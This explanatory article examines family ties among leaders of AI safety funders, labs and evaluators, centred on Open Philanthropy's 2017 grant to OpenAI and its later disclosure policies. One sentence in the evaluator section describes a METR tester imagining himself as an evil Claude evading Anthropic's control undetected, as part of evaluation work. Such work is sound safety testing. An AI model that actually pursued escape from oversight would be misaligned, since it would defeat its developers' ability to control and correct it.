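# Marital and family ties among leaders of AI safety funders, labs and evaluators

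## The people, the organisations and the ways a family tie can affect judgement

Several of the people who fund, build, test and oversee advanced artificial intelligence are married to one another, are siblings, or have children together. In the best documented case, Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, one of the largest charitable funders of work on AI risk, while his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. Another couple links an organisation that tests AI models to the board that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, has children with Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

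Colleagues marry in every profession, but in AI these ties attract attention because so much of the checking of AI companies is voluntary, and outsiders who rely on it have to take the checkers' independence partly on trust. A conflict of interest, which is not in itself misconduct, is a private interest that could improperly influence an official decision or appear to do so.

### Funders, labs and evaluators

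In this field, a lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Labs judge their own models before release, even though a delay costs them revenue and the people who decide usually own shares. Both companies have set up internal checks. Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock market listing, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, and a committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety and security across the company.

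Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funds AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. An employee called a grant investigator examines each possible grant and recommends for or against it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the organisation's resources at $20 billion in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and guessed that this was most of the money in the field. When a funder has that large a share, its opinion of a lab matters well beyond any grant to the lab itself, because the same staff help decide which academics, critics and testing organisations get the money to keep going. If they went easy on one lab, the most likely sign would be grants they didn't make, and outsiders have no list of these.

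An evaluator is an outside body that tests a lab's models or reviews its claims about risk. Recent work by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit evaluator, shows how closely evaluators can work with labs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how one tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining himself as an evil Claude that wanted to operate outside the company's control without getting caught. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a review of Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automated research.

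A company that pays its evaluator can expect a friendlier evaluation, and METR's funding rules address that. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a good deal of free model access from the companies. It says its highest priority is that its company assessments are accurate and impartial, and it promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it has not mitigated. Rules about donations cover money that reaches the organisation, but not money that reaches an employee's household through a spouse.

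Governments test models too. In the United States, the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does this.

All of these bodies are useful only to the extent that they can judge one another unfavourably. A funder may have to turn a lab down or pay for research that makes it look bad. An evaluator may have to publish a finding that a company's safeguards do not work, and a trustee may have to vote out a director. The family ties that matter for governance are those between someone who makes such a decision and someone it affects.

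### Who held which post

A claim that two people have a family tie needs support from a statement by them or their organisations, a court record, an official filing, or a report in an established news outlet. Gossip about relationships is common in small fields and cannot support a claim about governance.

Karnofsky's marriage meets that standard several times over. The Carnegie Endowment's *Holden Karnofsky*, its page on the former visiting scholar, states that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* includes almost the same disclosure and notes that he was an unpaid adviser. Mathews and Goldman's *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (2025), published in Fortune, reports on the marriage and on Daniela's brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive.

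Less is documented about the relationship between Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano. In *Biological Anchors*, published in February 2022, Alexander referred to them as engaged to each other, and they have since married. Court records reported by the press in July 2022 established that Zilis and Musk have children together.

| Person | Main posts | Family tie |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy: co-founder and chief executive, later co-chief executive; director of AI strategy from 2023. OpenAI board, 2017–2021. Carnegie Endowment, visiting scholar, 2024. METR, unpaid adviser (past). Anthropic, technical staff, since January 2025 | Husband of Daniela Amodei since August 2017; brother-in-law of Dario Amodei |
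| Daniela Amodei | OpenAI, 2018–2020, latterly vice president of safety and policy. Anthropic: co-founder and president; also chair of the board as of October 2026 | Wife of Karnofsky; sister of Dario Amodei |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, 2016–2020. Anthropic: co-founder, chief executive and director | Brother of Daniela Amodei |
| Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy, from July 2016; led its technical AI safety programme in 2024 and worked on its AI strategy in 2025. METR, technical staff, 2026 | Wife of Christiano; engaged by February 2022 |
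| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2017–2021. Alignment Research Center: founder, 2021; executive director again since August 2026. METR, board member and technical adviser (past). Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023–2024. US AI Safety Institute, head of safety from April 2024; now senior adviser to its successor. OpenAI Foundation board, since September 2026 | Husband of Cotra |
| Shivon Zilis | Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, executive since 2017. OpenAI board, 2020–2023 | Has children with Musk |
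| Elon Musk | OpenAI, co-founder in 2015, on the board until 2018. Chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX. Founder of the lab xAI, 2023 | Has children with Zilis |

Six of the seven have held a post at OpenAI. The exception is Cotra, who made her career at the funder. Open Philanthropy's *Ajeya Cotra* says she joined as a research analyst in the organisation's first years of AI grantmaking, and METR's *Ajeya Cotra* describes her present work as assessing the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. The organisations are also connected. METR's *Paul Christiano* notes that METR began as a project of his Alignment Research Center. In a field this closely connected, ties to old colleagues and former employers can also bias judgement to some extent, as family ties can. Marriage differs in that couples usually share finances and talk every day.

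### Four ways a tie can act

Shared household wealth is the easiest to see. If one spouse owns shares in a lab, both are better off when the shares rise. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, the law generally treats what either spouse earns during a marriage as the property of both. The sums can be very large. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025, according to Mathews and Goldman, and the company has since filed to sell shares to the public. The direction of any bias is also predictable, because both spouses gain from whatever raises the lab's value. Adult siblings and in-laws mostly keep their money separate, so this mainly affects couples.

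Family loyalty can affect judgement even when no money is at stake. People want a wife's or a brother's company to do well, hear its side of an argument first and most often, and would rather not sign a report that embarrasses it. The direction of the bias is less predictable than with a financial interest, because someone anxious to look fair may judge a relative's employer more harshly than a stranger would. That is also a bias, though critics rarely complain about it.

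Family ties can also spread confidential information. A funder's staff know which grants are coming, evaluators see models before the public does, and executives know when a product will ship. What one spouse learns in confidence may reach the other without either intending it. Some of this plausibly improves judgement, since a funder who hears candidly how a lab works may assess it better than one who has only read its announcements. But colleagues cannot tell what the person knew when giving advice. A lab that opens its systems to an evaluator also needs to be confident that nothing will reach a competitor through an employee's spouse.

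The last way a family tie can affect judgement is through career prospects. An employee of a funder or evaluator may hope to work at a lab one day, and a relative in a senior post there makes that more likely. The relative's career matters too, because a harsh finding about a company can make life awkward for a husband or sister who works there. Career prospects can affect judgement long before there is a job offer, so their influence is the hardest to disprove or put a date on.

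A family tie can involve some of these channels and not others. Karnofsky's tie to his wife could involve all four. He shares little wealth with his brother-in-law, but the other three channels could easily apply to that tie. A rule that covers only shareholdings would therefore miss it, even though it would cover his marriage.

### Kinds of conflict

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, has recommended definitions of three kinds of conflict of interest to its member governments. Its *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Sector* are for public officials and do not bind private foundations or labs, but the distinctions also suit them well. An actual conflict exists when someone's private interests could improperly influence how they perform their official duties. A potential conflict is one that would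 arise if the person took on relevant duties in the future. An apparent, or perceived, conflict exists when someone's private interests appear able to improperly influence their work but in fact could not.

Suppose a grant investigator's husband owns shares in a lab. If she has to recommend for or against a grant to that lab, she has an actual conflict of interest, even if someone with no tie to the lab would have made the same recommendation. If she works on farm animal welfare, another of Open Philanthropy's causes, the conflict is potential and would become actual if she took over the lab's grant. If a colleague handles the grant without her but outsiders believe she handled it, the conflict is apparent.

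An "actual" conflict of interest requires less than the term suggests: a private interest that could influence the decision, without proof that it did. When the interest has in fact compromised someone's work, the OECD calls this misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption. Outsiders can often establish from dates and job titles alone that a conflict existed, but showing that it changed a decision takes internal evidence of how the decision was made.

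The guidelines also reject banning private interests altogether, because everyone has some and overly strict rules may deter people from serving. They recommend that managers ask whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would think the organisation's integrity was at risk. The deterrence argument has some force in a field that relies heavily on a small number of specialists, but it supports managing conflicts rather than ignoring them.

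### What each remedy closes

There are four usual remedies: disclosure, recusal, divestment and leaving the post.

A conflict can be disclosed internally, to colleagues only, or publicly. Disclosure closes none of the four channels, and the OECD states that declaring an interest does not in itself resolve a conflict, but it lets other people discount the advice or insist on a stronger remedy. In 2024, Karnofsky told readers of his post *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that people who came across his arguments would have to decide for themselves how to weigh his conflict. That is honest, but the conflict is hard to weigh for a reader who knows neither the size of the shareholding nor what the couple discuss. The OECD accepts internal disclosure as sufficient in many cases and considers public disclosure more appropriate the more senior the official.

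Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. It prevents wealth, loyalty and career hopes from influencing that one decision, provided the person also stays out of the informal conversations beforehand. It keeps information from the person only if colleagues also withhold the documents, which the OECD lists as an option. A recent example involves employment rather than family. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, the foundation announced that, as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

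Recusal works best when conflicts are rare. If a conflict keeps recurring, the OECD advises reassigning the duties permanently. Recusal also works less well for the head of an organisation, because the decision then usually falls to people who know whom the head is married to and who depend on the head for pay and promotion.

Divestment (selling or giving away the financial interest) closes the wealth channel but leaves the other three open. Marriage can make divestment harder because the shares may belong to the spouse, who has made no promise to the funder or evaluator and may not want to sell. Shares in a company that has not yet listed on a stock exchange can also be hard to sell.

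Leaving the post is the most thorough remedy, since someone who no longer makes the decisions cannot bias them. It does not undo decisions already made, and the person keeps whatever they learned in the post. Moving to the lab that created the conflict also raises questions about their conduct in the post, even if that conduct was proper. The OECD notes that negotiating a future job while still in office is widely regarded as a conflict of interest.

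### Marriages that fall outside the subject

Moskovitz and Tuna's marriage creates no conflict of this sort, although they have more influence over AI safety funding than almost anyone. They are joint funders, with Open Philanthropy having been the main vehicle for their giving, and nobody expects either of them to act as an independent check on the other. If they held shares in a lab that their foundation had to judge, the conflict would come from the investment, not from their marriage.

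William MacAskill and Amanda Askell's marriage was over years before either held a post from which they could favour the other's employer. They separated in 2015 and later divorced. MacAskill is a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has brought much money and talent into AI safety. In 2022 he advised the charitable fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that invested $500 million in Anthropic. Askell, also a philosopher, joined OpenAI in 2018 and moved in 2021 to Anthropic, where she works on the character of its Claude models.

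## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017

Karnofsky's tie to the Amodei family was first relevant to a major decision in March 2017, about four years before Anthropic existed, when Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's executive director and was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was a researcher at OpenAI. As part of the deal, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy published all of this along with the grant.

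### What Open Philanthropy wanted from the deal

OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it chose. Under the offer, Karnofsky would also join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that he planned to visit about once a week. He expected to press for research on alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), for intensive analysis of the policy problems AI might cause, and for good basic research.

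Open Philanthropy expected general support for OpenAI to do some good by itself, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, particularly the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety. It wanted to be close to an industry organisation that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the research and employed some of the best people. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It also thought such organisations would be essential to creating conditions in which people could do useful safety research, and would give the subject legitimacy.

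DeepMind belonged to Google, so a charity could hardly have negotiated a seat on its board. That left OpenAI as close to the only option for a funder set on this strategy, regardless of any engagement between staff. This counts in the grant's favour, but it takes the strategy as given, and the head of the organisation that chose the strategy shared a house with OpenAI staff.

Open Philanthropy expected the amount to surprise readers, since it was much more than it had recommended for other groups working on AI risk. It justified the grant partly by saying it would pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also argued that a funder already working closely with OpenAI could react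 to events that nobody could plan for ten years ahead. It said that communicating its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult".

The forecast about OpenAI's importance has held up very well. It is harder to tell what the board seat achieved. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, partly to assess whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. The write-up contains no findings from any of these reviews.

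The size of the grant also gave Open Philanthropy some influence at OpenAI. OpenAI received about $117 million in contributions from 2017 to 2019, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the nonprofit's annual tax filings. If the full grant arrived on schedule, it made up roughly a quarter of that total. Contributions fell to $2.7 million in 2020, so Open Philanthropy evidently did not keep giving the nonprofit $10 million a year.

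### Who advised and who decided

Open Philanthropy described its decision process in one short paragraph. After OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy made a counter-proposal, its staff visited OpenAI's office and talked to the leadership. They also consulted Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and other organisations, including AI labs and safety groups.

Under the heading "Relationship disclosures", Open Philanthropy stated that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked for OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

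Open Philanthropy wrote that its judgement that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best-fitting organisations rested in large part on its technical advisers' views, but it did not name those advisers. If Amodei or Christiano was among them, at least one OpenAI employee helped persuade the funder that OpenAI was one of the two best fits. Open Philanthropy may have had good reason to ask them, since few people in 2017 knew both machine learning and the arguments about AI risk well, and it already had access to these two. A careful funder would still take facts about OpenAI from them and ask somebody else to make the judgement. Open Philanthropy did not say whether it had done that.

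It did not name the grant investigator either, although it mentioned that this person had reviewed the write-up. The omission is odd because Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, which covers a $25,000 grant from the same month, names Daniel Dewey as the investigator. One comparison doesn't show that Open Philanthropy treated the OpenAI grant as a special case, and the explanation may be trivial. Still, investigators at Open Philanthropy worked, directly or indirectly, for Karnofsky, and without the name readers could not see whether this one also had ties to OpenAI.

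Open Philanthropy also did not say who approved the grant or whether anyone recused themselves. Karnofsky or the two advisers may have stayed out of some discussions without a public record of it.

Karnofsky could hardly have stayed out altogether, because the grant was meant to put him personally on OpenAI's board. He had to agree to the role and presumably to discuss it with OpenAI. But he could have let others decide whether the role was worth $30 million. Moskovitz and Tuna were the obvious people to decide, because they were the main source of the money and the only people involved who did not depend on him for their jobs. They may well have done so. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, posted its own shorter account of the grant, which gave only the amount, the board seat and the rationale. It left out the relationships, including the engagement and the shared house.

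### Karnofsky and the Amodeis at OpenAI

The disclosure described the situation in March 2017, and the situation soon changed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy recommends the grant; Karnofsky, engaged to Daniela Amodei, is to join OpenAI's board |
| August 2017 | Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei marry |
| 2018 | Daniela Amodei joins OpenAI; Dario Amodei is a research director there |
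| By 2020 | Dario Amodei is vice president of research; Daniela Amodei is in charge of safety and policy as a vice president |
| Late 2020 | Both siblings leave OpenAI, and go on to found Anthropic |
| September 2021 | Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, joins OpenAI's board |
| Autumn 2021 | Karnofsky's name disappears from OpenAI's list of directors |

When Open Philanthropy made the grant, Karnofsky's household had little to gain from it financially, because Daniela had no job at OpenAI and OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to own. Any bias would have come from loyalty to a future brother-in-law and to housemates, or from hearing OpenAI's side at home. From 2018 Daniela, by then his wife, worked at OpenAI while Karnofsky sat on its board. OpenAI later set up a company with investors, and Karnofsky has since acknowledged a financial interest in OpenAI through her. The conflict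 therefore came to involve the couple's wealth after Open Philanthropy had published its disclosure, and it did not add her appointment to the write-up.

Her duties at OpenAI make the overlap more serious. Fortune's *Daniela Amodei* describes her as first an engineering manager and vice president of people, then senior vice president of safety and policy. Under the terms of the grant, Karnofsky was one of two directors with particular responsibility for safety and governance. If he still had that responsibility when she took the safety post, he was overseeing his wife's department. Dario also led several teams working on long-term safety research. OpenAI may have changed the arrangement to avoid this, but it has published nothing showing that it did.

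OpenAI had a conflict of interest policy that required directors and senior officers to disclose their interests every year. In *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, OpenAI wrote that its chief operating officer enforced the policy by reminding directors and officers of it annually and answering their questions. That is light enforcement, particularly for directors, who outrank the chief operating officer. The disclosures were also internal.

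OpenAI's tax returns give a misleading impression of family ties. Filers must state whether any officer, director, trustee or key employee has a family or business relationship with another. OpenAI answered no for 2018, according to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a copy of that year's filing, and again for 2020 in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Karnofsky was an unpaid director in both years.

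These answers may have been correct. "Key employee" is a technical category in the tax rules, narrower than the phrase suggests. In 2018 OpenAI listed Dario Amodei among its five best-paid staff outside that category, and it did not list Daniela. It also reported no business dealings with directors' relatives, but that question has its own thresholds and exceptions, and OpenAI attached no explanation. The returns don't establish that OpenAI broke a reporting rule, but they do show that a director's wife and brother-in-law can hold senior posts at a charity without the family ties appearing in the filing that outsiders would naturally check. In 2020 OpenAI counted four of its eight directors as independent. Karnofsky, who spent about three hours a week on board work, was probably one of them, because four other directors were paid by OpenAI or a related organisation.

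The New York Times reported, in a passage that Willison quotes in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, that a senior scientist who left to form Anthropic had earlier joined other researchers in asking the board to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The description fits Dario Amodei. The Times placed the episode in 2021, while Mathews and Goldman date the departures to late 2020, but Karnofsky was a director on either date. If the report is right and refers to Amodei, the family tie would have mattered a great deal, because the board had to consider removing its chief executive at the request of Karnofsky's brother-in-law. It is not public whether Karnofsky took part in the discussion. The attempt failed, so any sympathy he felt was not enough to persuade the board.

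Karnofsky stayed on the board beyond the three years of the grant. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber used tax filings and archived copies of OpenAI's website to date his departure to autumn 2021, but found no exact date or announcement. According to Loeber, Karnofsky said he left because his wife's part in starting Anthropic created a potential conflict of interest. That was a sound reason to leave, but it had already applied for at least several months of 2021, when he was a director of OpenAI while his wife was building a competitor.

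OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment on 8 September. She had worked under Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, and Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* describes her as his successor. Her appointment suggests that the job Open Philanthropy had in mind did not require Karnofsky himself, and that someone with a similar outlook and no relatives at OpenAI could do it. The seat later proved important, as Toner was on the board when it briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023.

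### Did the grant help the Amodeis' careers?

Open Philanthropy had put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board to influence its approach to safety, and OpenAI then made both his wife and his brother-in-law vice presidents. After the siblings founded Anthropic, critics in the effective altruism community raised the possibility that OpenAI's leaders had hoped these appointments would make Karnofsky go easier on them. One critic likened this to a company hiring its regulator's relatives. On this theory, the senior titles also later helped the siblings raise hundreds of millions of dollars for Anthropic.

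The order of events fits the theory, and OpenAI had a motive. Karnofsky had a vote on OpenAI's small board and ran an organisation that was supplying about a quarter of OpenAI's donations and would decide around 2020 whether to give more. The theory could be true even if he never asked for anything or even noticed.

Dario Amodei's qualifications, however, are a much better explanation for his post. He joined OpenAI before the grant, from Google, where he was a senior research scientist. As vice president he set OpenAI's overall research direction and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*. Those results came while he held the title, so they cannot be why he got it, but they make it very hard to believe that OpenAI gave him the post as a favour to a director.

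Daniela Amodei's case is less clear. She was not an AI researcher, and she arrived the year after the grant, when she was already married to a director. But she had worked in recruiting and in trust and safety, and according to the Wikipedia article *Daniela Amodei*, she joined the payments company Stripe as an early employee in 2013. Her experience inside a growing start-up made her a sensible choice to take charge of staff at OpenAI, which had 113 employees in 2018. She also managed the team during GPT-2's development before she moved to safety and policy.

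If a family connection did help her, it may have been her brother rather than Karnofsky, her husband. Her brother was a senior researcher at OpenAI, and his recommendation could have got her an interview even if Open Philanthropy had never funded OpenAI. The public record gives no way to separate her husband's influence from her brother's, so it can't show that the grant was responsible. Evidence from inside OpenAI might settle the question, such as who first suggested her and whether Karnofsky had any part in her hiring or promotion. Without that evidence, the theory is possible but unsupported in her case, and improbable in her brother's.

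The critics had a stronger case about the grant decision. One was confident that Karnofsky sincerely judged the grant to be good for the world, but argued that this was little comfort. The decision was close, because helping OpenAI might give Open Philanthropy influence over safety but might also speed up AI development, draw talented people into the field and add to the number of competitors. In such cases, a mild preference for a friend's employer can determine the outcome without the decision-maker noticing. Another critic took no position on whether the grant was unprincipled, but pointed out that there was no sign in the published process that Karnofsky or the two advisers had distanced themselves from the decision. This critic thought that organisations should avoid even the appearance of impropriety, so that outsiders do not have to judge case by case how suspicious to be.

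A defender of the grant replied that influencing an important lab was a sensible aim, which the first critic did not dispute. The defender also conceded that the grant would look highly suspicious to anyone who did not already trust Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy. This is a large concession because people who lack that trust have the most reason to read a conflict disclosure.

In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky described the board seat as a way for Open Philanthropy to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. He was repeating the original rationale and did not address the question of the appointments. Neither he nor Open Philanthropy seems to have responded to that question publicly.

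### How much the disclosure let readers judge

Open Philanthropy deserves credit for its disclosure. It named the people and included an engagement and a shared house, which many organisations would have considered private. It published these facts when the grant was new, in the same document as the case for the grant. Most later criticism of the grant, including the harshest, draws on this two-sentence disclosure.

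However, they were easy to miss because they came at the very end, just before the list of sources. Much earlier, Open Philanthropy had told readers that "some informal relationships" between the two organisations' staff would help them to communicate. Someone who stopped there might have assumed that these were only professional acquaintances. The same part of the write-up described OpenAI's leaders as highly "value-aligned" with Open Philanthropy, a judgement that readers might have taken differently had they known that some of the people involved lived together. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the text before publication, which is a reasonable way to catch errors but gave the recipient a chance to comment on the funder's account of their relationship.

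Readers who reached the end learned that Karnofsky had a conflict of interest and roughly what kind, but to judge how far to discount the recommendation, they also needed to know who had made it. In 2017, Open Philanthropy made the relationships public but not its procedure for handling them. It later stopped publishing such relationships and relied on internal procedure. Under a subsequent policy, it asks grant investigators to declare relatives, partners and close friends whose interests might overlap with their grants, and its legal team decides which conflicts require action.

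Open Philanthropy's account of the grant is consistent with two versions of how it was made. In one, an investigator with no friends at OpenAI studied the proposal, and Moskovitz and Tuna approved it on the merits. Karnofsky's engagement would then have mattered little. In the other, Karnofsky thought of the deal, his housemates vouched for their employer, and his own subordinates signed it off. The engagement and the shared house would then be good reasons to distrust the recommendation.

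## How Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures

In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing personal ties between its staff and the organisations it funded, which it had previously disclosed in its grant write-ups. It also removed most existing disclosures from its website, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Staff still had to disclose relationships internally, and the people who approved grants still had to consider them.

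Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the change: its thinking about which information was important to share had evolved, and some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It left a few old disclosures online, either because people had already discussed them publicly elsewhere or because readers needed them to understand the basic case for a grant. The OpenAI disclosure, which stayed up, plausibly qualified on both grounds. For new grants, Open Philanthropy said it might still publish a relationship when this would help others learn from its work and give more effectively. That exception is meant for other donors and does not obviously cover readers who want to know whether a friendship influenced a grant.

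Open Philanthropy had been growing less open for about a year. It once hoped that philanthropists would increasingly share their reasoning and mistakes, and until September 2016 it published an in-depth write-up of most grants. Open Philanthropy's *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* mainly cites staff time and some grantees' discomfort as reasons for sometimes writing less. Skipping a detailed write-up also removed the natural place for a relationship disclosure, although saving staff time is a poor reason to drop two sentences. In June 2017, Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded, and became a limited liability company. Unlike US charities, such companies generally do not have to publish their annual tax returns.

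Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married in the same month as the policy change. Nothing public suggests a connection, and Open Philanthropy left the disclosure of their engagement online. But the new policy did not require Open Philanthropy to disclose later developments, such as her job at OpenAI, on its website.

### How many grants had disclosures

Issa Rice, who tracked charitable donations and posted as riceissa (2017), published a table of 202 Open Philanthropy grants on 12 August 2017 and marked those with a relationship disclosure. Outsiders were discussing the policy change by the end of the month, so Rice seems to have recorded the disclosures just in time. The entries add up as follows.

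| Grants | Number | With a disclosure | Total value | Value with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 202 | 26 (13%) | $177.2 million | $84.1 million (47%) |
| AI risk | 11 | 6 (55%) | $43.7 million | $36.3 million (83%) |
| AI risk, without OpenAI | 10 | 5 (50%) | $13.7 million | $6.3 million (46%) |
| Everything except AI risk | 191 | 20 (10%) | $133.5 million | $47.7 million (36%) |

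About one in eight grants had a disclosure, but those grants made up nearly half the money. Three grants account for most of that money: one to OpenAI, one of $17.5 million to Target Malaria, which works on genetically modifying mosquitoes, and one of $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Even excluding OpenAI, half the AI risk grants had a disclosure, compared with a tenth of the grants to other causes. One would expect this in a small field where the funder hired people who already knew the researchers.

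The numbers are a rough guide. Rice's table groups marriages with friendships and past jobs, so it does not show how many of the 26 grants involved family. Some grants may be unmarked only because they had no detailed write-up, so a missing mark does not mean there was no relationship to disclose. The data also appear to come from the Donations List Website, whose contents Naik describes in *Open Philanthropy Project* as preliminary and not fully checked.

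The day before, Rice had sorted the same disclosures by person. Karnofsky appeared in disclosures for three grants worth $33.3 million together, the largest total for any person. The grants went to OpenAI, a neurobiology group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Dario Amodei appeared in two disclosures and Christiano in three. Internal disclosure is least useful for someone in Karnofsky's position, because the head of an organisation discloses mostly to subordinates.

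### The privacy argument and its critics

Privacy matters most for people with little power. If a researcher applying for a small grant once dated someone at the funder, a permanent web page about it would embarrass both of them and improve accountability only modestly. Disclosing friendships causes a milder version of the problem, because the funder has to decide in public who counts as a friend.

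The privacy argument is weaker for a marriage between senior people, which is usually already known. Open Philanthropy could have kept publishing close family ties and stopped publishing other relationships. It could also have left out the details, for example by stating only that an investigator had a close relative at the grantee and took no part in the decision. Readers might have guessed who was involved if the grantee was small, but they would have known how the funder handled the conflict. Removing old disclosures protected privacy less than ending new ones, because the old ones had already been public for months or years and Rice's lists preserved the names.

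Open Philanthropy also argued that if it refused every grant with a personal connection, it would miss some of its best opportunities. This is a good reason to make such grants, but not to keep the connections private. Open Philanthropy's essay *Hits-based Giving* had acknowledged that when the case for a grant is hard to separate from the relationships around it, there is "a greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective". The organization accepted this risk because it was looking for a few grants with very large effects rather than those with the strongest evidence.

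A commenter quoted that essay in response to *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020), which asked for opinions on a draft conflict-of-interest policy for another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. In the same discussion, the pseudonymous commenter Larks wrote that Open Philanthropy's non-disclosure made its work significantly less trustworthy, because readers had to assume a real chance that any given decision was unfairly biased. Larks added that Open Philanthropy's reasons for sharing less about its grants in general, such as the complexity of the issues and the risk of helping hostile actors, had little to do with conflicts of interest.

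Larks also gave probably the best defence of the policy. Open Philanthropy mainly advises a very small number of wealthy people, who presumably see the private details and have a lot of influence over it. Larks compared it to a private company, which owes the public almost no disclosure. The comparison works if only the donors' money is at stake, but it works less well in AI safety, where Open Philanthropy's grants help determine who checks the labs and people who aren't its donors rely on those checks.

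GiveWell, which raises money from the public, still names people. Its *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated in May 2025) includes an employee whose husband chaired a grantee's advisory board, and a grantee's co-founder who had stayed several times in a house that Karnofsky shared. It also includes Daniela Amodei, a member of GiveWell's board. In early 2025 the heads of two organisations that GiveWell funds were trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so she recuses herself from the board's decisions about them and their organisations. The page does not mention that she is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, perhaps because he no longer worked there. GiveWell's disclosures have gaps, but it has kept them up for more than a decade, which suggests that the loss of privacy is bearable.

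### How the internal procedure works

For years, outsiders could read little more than Open Philanthropy's short disclosure policy. In *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, Kaufman (2023) noted that he and others could not see the full policy. He also disclosed that his employer had received money from Open Philanthropy and that his wife was on GiveWell's board. In April 2024, Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied that the organization had published a summary.

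Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* includes the example of an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Suppose the employee is a grant investigator in AI safety, and her husband becomes research director of a charity seeking money from her programme.

Disclosure at Open Philanthropy starts with a list that every investigator has to keep of the relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict in their grantmaking. Besides relatives, romantic partners and close friends, the list covers former employers, anyone who supports the investigator financially, and professional mentors or mentees. Investigators only have to list those that might overlap with their own grants, so an investigator who funded animal welfare would probably not have to list a husband who worked on AI. An outsider may know about the marriage and can look up the husband's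 job, but can't see whether she listed him because that information is internal.

The investigator must update her list at least once a year. If he starts his job in February and she next updates the list in December, ten months could pass before she discloses it. Open Philanthropy tells investigators to aim to keep their lists current but leaves the timing partly to their judgement. It may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue, and it promises never to hold excessive disclosure against anyone. Outsiders can compare the date of his appointment with the date of a grant. A grant soon afterwards would give them reason to ask questions, but they could not find out when she told her colleagues.

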